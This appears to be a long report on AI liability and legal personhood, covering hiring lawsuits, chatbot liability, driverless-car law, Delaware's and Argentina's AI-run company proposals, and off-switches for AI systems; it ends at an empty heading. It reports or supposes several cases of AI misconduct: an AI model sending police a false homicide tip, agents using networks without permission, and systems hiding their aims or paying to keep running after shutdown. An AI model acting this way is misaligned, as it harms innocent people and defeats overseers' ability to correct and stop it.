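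More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for much larger groups, which it said could include millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and that there is no evidence that those features scored most of the 15,000. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings.

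Workday also compares the 112 employers in the plaintiffs' statements that had enabled a disputed feature with nearly 500 that had not. It says applicants to both groups reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence. This is a crude version of Dahl's comparison, and it proves little, because most applications for most jobs end that way. A better comparison would test whether older applicants did worse, relative to younger ones, where the features were on. The plaintiffs may not be able to show that either, because, according to Workday, the data they obtained contains no ages and their expert gave no opinion on causation.

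The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, about four years after the suit began. If Workday wins, applicants would have to sue individually over jobs that may have paid little, and few would do so. The agency theory could then remain law but have little effect on what vendors do.

### Blaming the software

Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for what a chatbot on its website told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto for about C$1,640 and applied for the refund, but the airline refused.

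In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

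The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also rested on negligence and on Moffatt's reasonable reliance on the answer, so a customer who talked a chatbot into an implausible promise would have a much weaker claim. But the airline's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a human clerk, since companies are normally liable for what their clerks tell customers.

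California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to everyone in the supply chain, so a developer cannot use this defence even when the claimant has already failed to get money from the user.

Suppose an AI agent controls the heating in a block of flats and turns it off during a freeze to save money. A pipe bursts and floods the shop next door. Under AB 316, the landlord cannot defend against the shopkeeper's claim by saying that the agent acted on its own. But the law expressly preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so he can still argue that the pipe would have burst anyway, that no careful landlord could have foreseen what the agent did, or that the installer was at fault.

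The second of those arguments, that nobody could have predicted what the AI did, could bring back much of what the statute removes, because it is close to saying that the AI did it by itself. It also sounds more convincing the more surprising an agent's behaviour is. AB 316 therefore helps victims less than its wording might suggest, though it does prevent a company from claiming that its software was independently to blame.

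Connecticut has a similar rule for employment. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers there from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, so they cannot blame a vendor's algorithm. In California, the vendor Workday argues that employers made the decisions. If other states adopt both approaches, an applicant could sue either the employer or the vendor.

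### Traffic law without a driver

Much of traffic law applies to drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped the car but had no driver to ticket. Driverless cars can still get parking tickets, because the registered owner is responsible for them. Waymo's cars received 589 in San Francisco in 2024.

Legislatures have chosen different substitutes for the driver. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the automated driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law. Florida's statute names the driving system as the operator when it is engaged. Like Virginia's rule for delivery robots, this applies existing traffic rules to a new kind of vehicle. It does not give the system legal status, and the system cannot pay a fine. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force,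 requires a company to take responsibility for how each approved model drives itself. The person in the driving seat is then immune from prosecution for the way the car drives.

Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 California law, AB 1777, has allowed police to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic rule in autonomous mode. Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no automatic fine, but it also goes to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit to operate.

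A fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to Waymo, but losing its permit would stop the whole fleet. Central reporting also suits the technology, because ten notices about the same junction may reveal a fault in every car that runs the software, rather than in one driver. Nobody collects wrongly refused insurance claims in this way, which is partly why Omar's insurer could keep making the same mistake. The system still depends on police noticing the offence and the department acting before someone gets hurt.

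Criminal law is harder to apply, because serious offences usually require a person to have been reckless or at least careless. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

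The driver had failed to do her job. But Uber had designed that job, which was to watch a car that seldom needed help, and people are bad at such work. Putting a person in charge of an automated system can therefore make someone legally responsible for accidents without doing much to protect the public.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act tries to make oversight effective before harm occurs. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can properly oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

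These requirements match much of what the experiments suggest a reviewer needs. But the Act does not set a minimum time for each case, or require employers to test whether reviewers notice mistakes. An insurer could train its handlers well, authorise them to reverse any refusal and then give them 20 refusals to sign in ten minutes. A regulator might decide that this was not effective oversight, but it would have to look at how the office worked as well as its written procedures.

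The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 would not help Omar even then, because the list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims on home insurance. Many AI agents would also fall outside Article 14. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system counts as high-risk if its intended use is on the list or if it is part of a regulated product. A general office assistant meets neither condition, although a user might ask it to rank job applicants.

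The Act also divides duties among the company that makes a model, the company that builds a system with it and the organisation that uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make this division less reliable, because each party has only part of the information. The model's maker may not know which tools the agent can use, and the organisation using the agent may not know how the model behaves when one of those tools fails.

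### Testing the liability gap

A liability gap is a harm for which no person or company can be held responsible under existing rules. Mukherjee and Chang argue that AI agents create many such gaps. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright holder cannot sue the agents. The user asked only for something lawful and did not know about the copying, and the developer can point out that its product has many lawful uses.

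Everyone in the example has a defence, but some of those defences might fail. A court might decide that someone who releases an agent onto the web is responsible for what it copies. California's AB 316 would not settle the matter, because US copyright law is federal.

Mukherjee and Chang suggest a solution without personhood, in which courts examine the agent's goals, predictions and safeguards in place of a human's intent, foresight and care, then trace each one back to the people who shaped it. For example, if the logs show that the agent predicted a breach of copyright and continued because its developer had not included a check, the developer looks careless. If someone kept the logs, this approach could make fault much easier to prove.

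But "liability gap" covers several quite different problems, and better evidence of fault does not solve all of them.

Sometimes the law is clear about who is liable, but the victim can't find that person. If a fraudster rents a server under a false name and uses an AI agent to empty a pensioner's bank account, he must repay the money. Courts can order hosting companies and banks to identify their customers, but a careful fraudster will have lied to them too. Making liability stricter doesn't help the pensioner if the fraudster remains unknown.

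Hit-and-run accidents raise the same problem. The law requires number plates, which make drivers easier to trace, and in Britain a body funded by motor insurers compensates people injured by untraced drivers. Governments could similarly require AI agents that make payments to carry an identifier linked to a verified user. Criminals would evade the rule, but banks and shops could refuse to deal with agents without one.

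In other cases, the victim can identify the person responsible, but that person has too little money to cover the damage. Suppose a student with £500 in savings launches an agent that does £50,000 of damage to a small company's records. The company would win in court but recover almost nothing. Stricter liability would make the case easier to win, but it wouldn't increase the amount the company could recover from the student. Someone could also exploit this weakness deliberately by running an agent through a company with no assets.

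Compulsory insurance is the usual answer. Most countries require it for cars, and California requires companies that operate driverless cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages. Insurers would also have a reason to charge more for dangerous agents or refuse to cover them. But they need claims data to set sensible prices, and there is still little of it for agents. Requiring insurance for an agent that only sorts its owner's email would also be excessive.

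Harm that is nobody's fault is the hardest problem. Negligence law makes people pay when they fail to take reasonable care, but some harm happens even when everyone takes it. Suppose a company's AI agents do a million jobs a year, and one job in 100,000 harms a stranger, at an average cost of £20,000. Ten people a year lose a total of £200,000. An extra check would prevent all ten cases but cost £500,000 a year. A court would probably not call the company careless for omitting the check, so the ten victims would bear their own losses.

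Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate victims even though it had been careful, at a cost of £200,000 a year, or 20p per job. It still would not buy the check at £500,000, but if the price fell to £150,000, it would immediately have a reason to. A negligence rule should in theory give it the same reason, because leaving out such a cheap check would then be careless. But a victim would first have to discover that the check existed and prove what it cost.

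This problem arises less often with human employees, because an employer must usually pay for an employee's negligence even if it chose and supervised her well. That rule requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software that is not a person cannot commit one. A court could instead ask whether the software's conduct would have been careless in a human employee, but that would extend the law.

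Several existing rules don't require fault, and they cover more cases than claims of a legal gap imply. Omar's contract entitles him to his money no matter how carefully the insurer chose its system, and a contract made by a shopping agent likewise binds the user. Mobley does not need to prove that anyone at Workday meant to discriminate. Article 22 gives people rights against an automated decision even if the decision was accurate.

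Product liability is another such rule. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

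The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. American law is less certain. Mukherjee and Chang note that an influential summary of US product-liability law is written mainly for tangible goods, and that courts disagree about how far it extends to software.

These rules leave out people who have no contract with the company and suffer financial loss or damage to their reputation. One of Anthropic's models, for example, sent the police a false homicide tip. If officers had questioned an innocent man because of it and he had lost his job, he would have had no contract with Anthropic and no physical injury or damaged property to support a product claim. He would probably have had to prove that the company had been careless, using records that only the company held.

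Strict liability could cover him. The law already applies it to some things that cause harm and cannot be sued, such as wild animals. If a tiger escapes from a well-built cage, its keeper must usually pay for the injuries it causes. But most AI agents are much less dangerous than tigers, and making companies pay for every loss an agent contributed to would discourage many useful agents. Courts normally restrict claims for purely financial loss even against careless humans, because one mistake can affect an almost unlimited number of people.

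A narrower rule could make whoever deploys an agent strictly liable for actions it directs at a particular outsider, such as filing a police report about him or closing his account. Unlike a customer, someone named in a police report never had the chance to choose a different company or ask for better terms.

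## What would legal status add to the power AI systems already have?

If Claude Haiku 4.5 had been a legal person when it sent its false homicide tip, a man who lost his job because of the tip could have sued the model itself. He would have recovered nothing unless the model could also legally own property, which it cannot do now.

A legislature that granted some of the rights in the bundle would have to decide who gets them. It could make the AI system itself a legal person. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots in 2017, but the EU never created it. The legislature could instead let an AI system manage a company, which would be the legal person. Delaware and Argentina are considering versions of this approach.

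### Eight rights

The table assumes the first option, in which the AI system itself holds the right.

| Right | What an AI system can do today through others | What status would change | Is the power new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Spend from an account that belongs to its user | The user could not take the money back | Yes |
| Making contracts | Conclude contracts that bind its user | The contract would bind the system instead | Hardly; it mainly moves the debt |
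| Suing | Draft the papers for a claim that its user brings | It could bring claims that its user opposed, or sue the user | Yes |
| Being sued | Nothing; victims sue the people or companies responsible | Victims would have another defendant | No; it makes the system's role more visible |
| Limited liability | Trade for a company whose owners risk only what they put in | Owners would get similar protection without forming a company | No; the benefit goes to the owners |
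| Protection from shutdown | Keep running while its operator finds it useful | The operator would need a legal reason to stop it | Yes, and it makes the system's other powers more durable |
| Speech | Publish through a company that has free-speech rights | It could challenge a restriction that the company accepted | Partly |
| Voting | Try to influence people who vote | It could vote | Yes |

Suppose Rosa, the café owner, gives her purchasing agent $10,000 to trade with. At present she can cancel its card and keep whatever is left. If the agent owned the money, she would have no more right to it than to an employee's savings, and the agent could pay another company to run it after she switched it off.

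Software that holds the private key to a crypto wallet can already keep the money in it from the software's owner. But if a thief copies the key and empties the wallet, the software has no legal claim against him. If the software could legally own the money and sue, it could go to court to recover it. A human representative could sue on its behalf, as Te Pou Tupua can for the Whanganui River, but the representative would then hold much of the power.

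Giving the agent a right to make contracts would mostly help Rosa. If the agent were the buyer, the roaster could claim only the agent's own money, not Rosa's. This would work much like a modern version of the Roman peculium, a fund that a slave managed and that generally limited the master's liability for the slave's contracts.

A right to free speech would matter most where a company and its AI system disagreed. If a state banned chatbots from discussing candidates in the week before an election, and the developer decided to comply, a chatbot with speech rights could still challenge the ban. In practice, a campaign group would probably bring the challenge in the chatbot's name.

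The designs described below do not give AI systems a vote. Doing so would be unworkable because a developer could start a million copies on the morning of an election. A less obvious route to a vote is through a company. Fenwick Island, a beach town in Delaware, has let companies that own property there vote in town elections, so a company managed by an AI agent might qualify.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

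AI agents can already run small businesses. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set the prices and hired the staff since April. Luna has a good deal of real authority but no formal authority. If a Delaware corporation owned the shop, for example, the corporation's directors would have to be human.

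The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a new kind of company with an AI agent as its legal manager. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. During the trial period, the member would have to be a Delaware company or similar organisation. The agent would run the business and record every action it took in a signed log. If the company lost its agent, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

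The member would have to supply enough capital for the business. The AIC's assets would have to exceed its debts by a minimum amount, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. Under the draft, the secretary of state would set the minimum.

In return, the member would get protection from liability. Normally, a company that uses an AI agent is liable for what the agent does. Under the draft, the member would not be liable merely because the AIC was its instrument or agent, as long as the AIC had adequate capital at the time. The protection would not cover fraud or wilful lawbreaking. The member would also lose the protection if it knew, or should have known, that the AIC was doing business outside its stated purpose.

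*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) is a Fortune article by Delaware's secretary of state and the head of Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state. They argue that a legal identity would make an agent's conduct traceable and give victims a defined entity to seek damages from. They also expect autonomous businesses to move offshore if no American state accommodates them.

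The log would make an agent's actions more visible, at least to the member and the state. The public would see much less, because the draft exempts company-submitted records from Delaware's freedom of information law. The claim that the draft would give victims someone to sue for damages is weaker, because they can usually already sue the company that deployed the agent, and the draft would often replace that company with an AIC that had less money.

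Other parts of the draft would help victims. Courts would presume that an agent knows any fact it can derive from its training, and that it intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. If an agent managing an AIC sent a false homicide tip, a court would start by presuming that the agent meant the police to act on it, which would make a claim much easier to prove. However, a legislature could adopt the same presumptions for ordinary companies that use AI agents, without creating a new kind of company or protecting its owner.

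AICs would exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can relax selected rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company could run its test for up to 24. A committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice would decide which companies to admit. As drafted, AICs could trade only with other organisations, and would have to tell them who the member was, when the test would end and that the member was protected from liability. A stranger harmed by an AIC would not have received this information beforehand.

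The secretary of state could suspend a company immediately or order its dissolution if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the member was breaking the law, going beyond the approved test or otherwise harming the state or its residents. The member could appeal only to the committee, which she chairs. Applicants would also have to swear that they had the technical ability to switch off their agent.

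The agent itself would gain very little. The member could retrain it, or dissolve the company at any time. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the member may bring a case in the company's name. An AIC without a member would have to dissolve, so nobody could use one to carry out Bayern's plan for a company that no human owns.

Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that the bill was still a draft, and Spotlight Delaware expects the legislature to receive it in 2027. It would need a three-fifths majority in both houses because it includes a tax. In October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the bill, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

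Delaware has a financial interest in the plan, since taxes and fees on companies supply about a third of its revenue. Spotlight Delaware quotes Patibanda-Sanchez telling a public meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". The plan could still be a good one, but the state's interest is a reason to judge the trial by what happens to people who deal with AICs as well as by how many companies sign up.

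### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to rewrite the country's company law, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The government promotes the bill as allowing "non-human corporations". The bill offers two ways to run a company with AI.

The simpler one is in Article 14 of Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026). Any company that does its ordinary business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing human staff, would count as an automated company. It would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and would be liable with its own assets for harm its agents caused. Its members would risk only the money they had promised to contribute. Article 14 sets no minimum capital and does not require a log. The bill would also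 prevent company registries from adding conditions.

The second is a new type of company that uses a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, to record ownership and carry out decisions automatically. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter to set it up and accept unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

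The promoter's unlimited liability would end once the company was properly registered. Someone an agent harmed a year later would have to rely on the company's assets, unless a human manager had personally done something wrong.

Stanciuc also reports that a company would not need human shareholders. The draft defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to it, but those persons can be companies. A company without human shareholders would therefore presumably belong to another company, and anyone looking for a human owner might have to search through several companies.

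ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) says the bill would give AI legal personhood, and reports critics' fears that Argentina would become a "laboratory of artificial impunity". The claim about personhood is wrong, because the draft text makes the company the legal person. Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company regulator, makes this point in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026). He says the bill does less than the media suggest and that AI is not yet a legal subject in Argentina, though he would like to make it one to regulate it.

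The critics' worry about impunity is more reasonable. Argentine companies can already use AI agents, so the bill would add little to what agents can do. But it would officially approve companies with no staff, without requiring the capital or records that Delaware would.

The Senate was debating the bill on 24 June, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). It had not become law by late September.

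### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, proposes using legal status to influence AI agents directly. It begins with an imaginary case in which someone lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a group of cheap AI agents. Three months later, federal agents explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The cheap AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the change.

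One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, make contracts and go to court. It would act through a digital certificate, which works like a signature that nobody can forge. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $500 with one supplier.

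An action without the certificate would have no legal effect, so a bank or supplier would insist on seeing it. Every valid transaction would then be traceable to a human owner, who would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

That works well for loans and purchases, but many harmful acts do not need legal recognition. An agent can break into a network or send the police a false tip without showing a certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and consider making A-corps compulsory. Even then, the scheme would work only if websites and network operators turned away agents that could not identify themselves.

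The more ambitious part of the proposal uses fines to change an agent's incentives. An agent needs resources such as computing power to achieve its goals, and an A-corp would let it control some. If a court fined the A-corp, the agent would have fewer resources. Suppose a misleading advertisement would earn $5,000 but carried a 20% chance of a $40,000 fine. The expected fine is $8,000, so an agent that wanted money for its goals would not run the advertisement.

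Arbel and colleagues also expect agents to share control of an A-corp only with agents that have the same goals, since agents with other goals would waste its money. Over time, each A-corp would become a stable unit that a court could usefully punish. This requires AI systems to plan ahead and to care about keeping resources, but not to be conscious. The threat of a fine next year would do little to deter an agent that only wants to finish its current task.

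The owner's rights create a further problem. The agent has less reason to protect the A-corp's money if the owner can take it out whenever he likes, but if he can't, the agent has funds that no human can withdraw. The agent's incentive to protect the money therefore grows with its independent power.

### One business, a hundred companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank asks who would pay when an AI entity with limited liability causes harm. He identifies two main problems in a summary reproduced in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026). Owners could split a business among many companies that each hold little money, and a fault in one AI model could affect all of them at once.

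Suppose a business has 100 AI agents that control the heating in office buildings, and sets aside $10,000 of capital for each. One agent makes a mistake, a pipe bursts, and the water does $800,000 of damage to the factory next door. The business has $1 million in total, but how much the factory's owner recovers depends on how the business has divided that money.

| Number of companies | Agents in each | Capital in each | Factory recovers | Factory loses |
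|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1 million | $800,000 | $0 |
| 10 | 10 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| 100 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $790,000 |

Dividing the business also makes the owner less careful. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 10% a year, and an extra check costing $50,000 a year would prevent it. With one company, the check saves the owner an average of $80,000 a year, so he pays for it, but with ten companies it saves him only $10,000, so he doesn't. A ban on one-agent companies would not help much, because the owner already gets most of the protection with ten agents in each company.

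People divided businesses in this way long before AI. One New York taxi owner had ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. After one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held in 1966 that the victim's complaint, as written, gave no grounds for holding the owner personally liable. Taxi companies need cars and drivers, but, as Zucca points out, AI entities cost almost nothing to create.

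Delaware's draft does not limit how many AICs a member can own. The draft's $1,000 annual tax on each AIC would make a hundred companies too expensive for the heating business, but not ten. During the trial, the committee could refuse someone who asked for ten companies to do one job. That safeguard might disappear if Delaware later made AICs generally available, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to do.

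A potentially much stronger safeguard in the draft requires the member to add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty would make the member cover the factory's remaining $700,000, so dividing the business would achieve nothing. But under another section, the member is not liable "by way of contribution or otherwise" for the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which rule prevailed, unless the legislature clarified the text first.

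Argentina's bill would let a court disregard a company used to frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of intent to defraud them. The factory could argue that the ten companies were used this way. But courts would have to apply this exception narrowly, and each victim would have to win the argument separately.

Splitting an agent's work among many A-corps could also defeat the incentives each one creates. If copies of the agent pursue the same goal through 100 A-corps and a fine bankrupts one, the other 99 can continue.

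Zucca's second problem would remain even if nobody divided anything. Suppose each of the 100 heating agents has a 0.4% chance every year of causing $50,000 of damage, which makes an average of $20,000 a year for the whole business. If the mistakes are independent, the business's $1 million is ample, because it would cover 20 such mistakes in one year. If they come from a single fault in the model that all the agents share, all 100 agents fail together about once in 250 years. The average loss is the same, but the victims then have $5 million of damage and only $1 million to claim from.

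Ordinary capital rules may not cover this risk. EU regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A failure that happens once in 250 years is rarer than that, so such a rule would require no capital for it.

The model's developer is in the best position to find the fault but would bear only a small part of the loss. Zucca compares the developer to a lender that packages its loans and sells them to investors. Regulators make such lenders keep at least 5% of the risk to give them some reason to lend carefully. Zucca calculates that an AI developer would have to bear nearly all the losses that the companies using its model could not pay. If nobody could observe its safety work, the developer would have to bear all the harm that its model's defects caused.

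Zucca would therefore combine the liabilities of all companies under common control, make developers liable for defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover that liability. The first change deals directly with the divided heating business. Developer liability is harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, because its developer may earn nothing from the businesses that use it. Delaware's draft and Argentina's Article 14 include neither change and focus on the company that uses the agent.

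### Could the law switch off a person?

An AIC's member could shut down its agent at any time. If the law instead recognised an AI system as a natural person, with the basic rights of a human being, its operator could no longer treat deletion as a purely technical decision. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark as prominent opponents of AI rights. These opponents worry that rights would make it harder to justify a compulsory off-switch for dangerous systems.

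Alexander and Simon reply that American law would allow an off-switch even for AI systems with full rights. They distinguish permanent deletion from suspension, which stores the system's current state and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that it can be restarted later with nothing lost. Courts often balance one person's rights against another's safety. Alexander and Simon conclude that courts would permit suspension, subject to regular review, in almost every situation that matters for safety, but that deletion would be much harder to justify.

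They do not think current AI systems qualify as natural persons, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that do. They ask what the law should do if such systems appear.

The argument is convincing for emergencies. Police can arrest a suspect without a court's approval and bring her before a judge afterwards. A similar rule would let an operator stop a dangerous system within seconds and defend the decision later. Alexander and Simon add that a system with rights might cooperate because it could expect fair treatment, while one facing deletion would have more reason to resist. That is possible, but only if the system cares about its future and believes what people promise it.

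The opponents' worry is more serious once the emergency is over. Keeping a system suspended would presumably require showing that it was still dangerous, and a system good at hiding its aims might pass the review. Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI system could help with these reviews, but people would first need good evidence that the reviewer was reliable.

Courts would also have to decide whether the legal person was the model or each running copy of it. If each copy were a person, halting the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform could lead to 30,000 hearings. If the model were the person, one hearing might be enough, even though the copies had done different things.

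A company usually retires a model because a newer one is better or cheaper to run, not because the old one is dangerous. If the old model had legal status, the company could not justify retiring it on public safety grounds and might have to keep its weights. Keeping weights is cheap enough that Anthropic has already promised to do it for the models it releases. A right to keep running would cost far more, because the company would have to supply computing power for as long as the right lasted.

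## Does the gap make the personhood question more or less pressing?

AI systems already help to deny medical treatment, set rents and persuade people to sign petitions, though they have no legal personhood. Some people conclude that the personhood question is a distraction from regulating companies. Others think the gap between AI systems' power and their legal status makes the question urgent, but disagree about whether the law should grant them rights or permanently prohibit anyone from doing so.

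### Regulating conduct first

The argument for treating personhood as less pressing is that AI systems can greatly affect people without legal status, and that the companies that make and use them already have legal duties that a legislature can extend. On this argument, legislatures should regulate conduct first and can leave the question of status for later.

Stanger and Schneier hold the stronger view that rights belong to human beings, who must answer for the machines they build. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. They also regard talk of robot rights as a smoke screen that could protect companies from accountability.

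Companies can seek protection from liability without claiming any legal status for their software. Stanger and Schneier describe a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words and that product-liability law did not apply because the company offered a service. In May 2025, the judge accepted neither argument. Neither depended on the chatbot being a person, so a ban on AI personhood would not have affected them.

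### Four bans on AI personhood

Idaho passed the first exclusion law, a statute that forbids recognising AI systems as legal persons, in 2022. North Dakota followed in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes these laws, reports that legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 states.

AI was almost an afterthought in the early laws against AI personhood, whose supporters mainly opposed environmentalism and animal rights. Idaho's law (Idaho Code, *Personhood Status*, 2023) also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", so a river there could not be a legal person, as the Whanganui is in New Zealand. Utah's law adds plants, land, weather and atmospheric gases, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

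Tennessee's law excludes only machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, listing AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine. FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *HB 849* (2025), records votes of 93–2 and 26–6 in favour. The sponsors gave their reasons in the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), but the law does little about any of the three problems in that title.

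A company that wants an AI chief executive can give a human the title and have her follow the software's recommendations. Similarly, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. He lost, but a law like Tennessee's would not have kept him off the ballot, because he is human. The law also places no new duty on the makers of AI companions.

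Tennessee's governor signed a more useful law in the same month. It bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising it as able to act as a qualified mental health professional, and people can sue to enforce it (LexBlog, 2026). The law took effect on 1 July 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works, but it at least restricts a claim that companies might otherwise make to vulnerable people.

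AI Frontiers expects the exclusion laws to have little immediate impact, because AI systems already lack rights. The laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood. That might matter because, as Ehrett (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, law develops by analogy, so a lawyer could build a plausible case for AI personhood on earlier decisions about corporate rights.

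According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the Idaho and Utah laws are meant to bind lawmakers and agencies as well as courts. But a legislature can normally repeal its own statutes, so the restriction on lawmakers is mostly symbolic.

None of the four laws addresses whether software can run a company. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, as introduced, keeps corporations, firms, companies and associations within the definition of a person. American states generally recognise companies formed in other states. So if Delaware creates its artificial intelligence company, Tennessee would probably treat such a company as a person, even if an AI agent managed it.

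The exclusion laws therefore support the view that conduct matters more than status, at least for now. AI Frontiers accepts that an AI system could use legal rights to gain wealth or political power at everyone else's expense, but adds that a sufficiently powerful one might do so "without legal status anyway". That is a good reason not to rely on exclusion laws for protection. Legal status could still do harm, though, because a right to own property or to keep running would make the system's power harder to take away.

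### Deciding by default

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks governments must not wait. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he said that bots had been operating on social media "as functional persons for at least a decade", and that anyone who objected should have acted ten years ago. The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) reports the speech.

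Harari argues that something can act as a person before the law recognises it as one. Once enough people are used to that, the decision about whether to recognise it has in effect been made for them. He expects the same to happen in financial markets, courts and churches within ten years, and concludes that countries must decide now.

The social media example supports the first premise, since bots can post, argue and gather followers among people who take them for human. But it also suggests that personhood was the wrong thing to decide, because the bots could have posted just as much if every country had banned AI personhood in 2016. A rule about accounts would have been more relevant, such as California's law, which since 2019 has prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

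Harari's point about other countries is harder to answer with rules on conduct. He asked what a country that rejected AI personhood would do if the United States granted it to millions of AIs, which then ran millions of companies. Countries usually recognise companies formed abroad, because refusing would disrupt trade. A bot needs only an account, which the platform can close. But abolishing a new kind of legal person would hurt people who had dealt with it in good faith, since it could own buildings, owe wages and hold contracts in many countries.

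Waiting is therefore riskier for some decisions than for others. A government that fails to regulate chatbots this year can do so next year without much difficulty, but it would find it much harder to abolish a popular type of company.

### The fear of a ratchet

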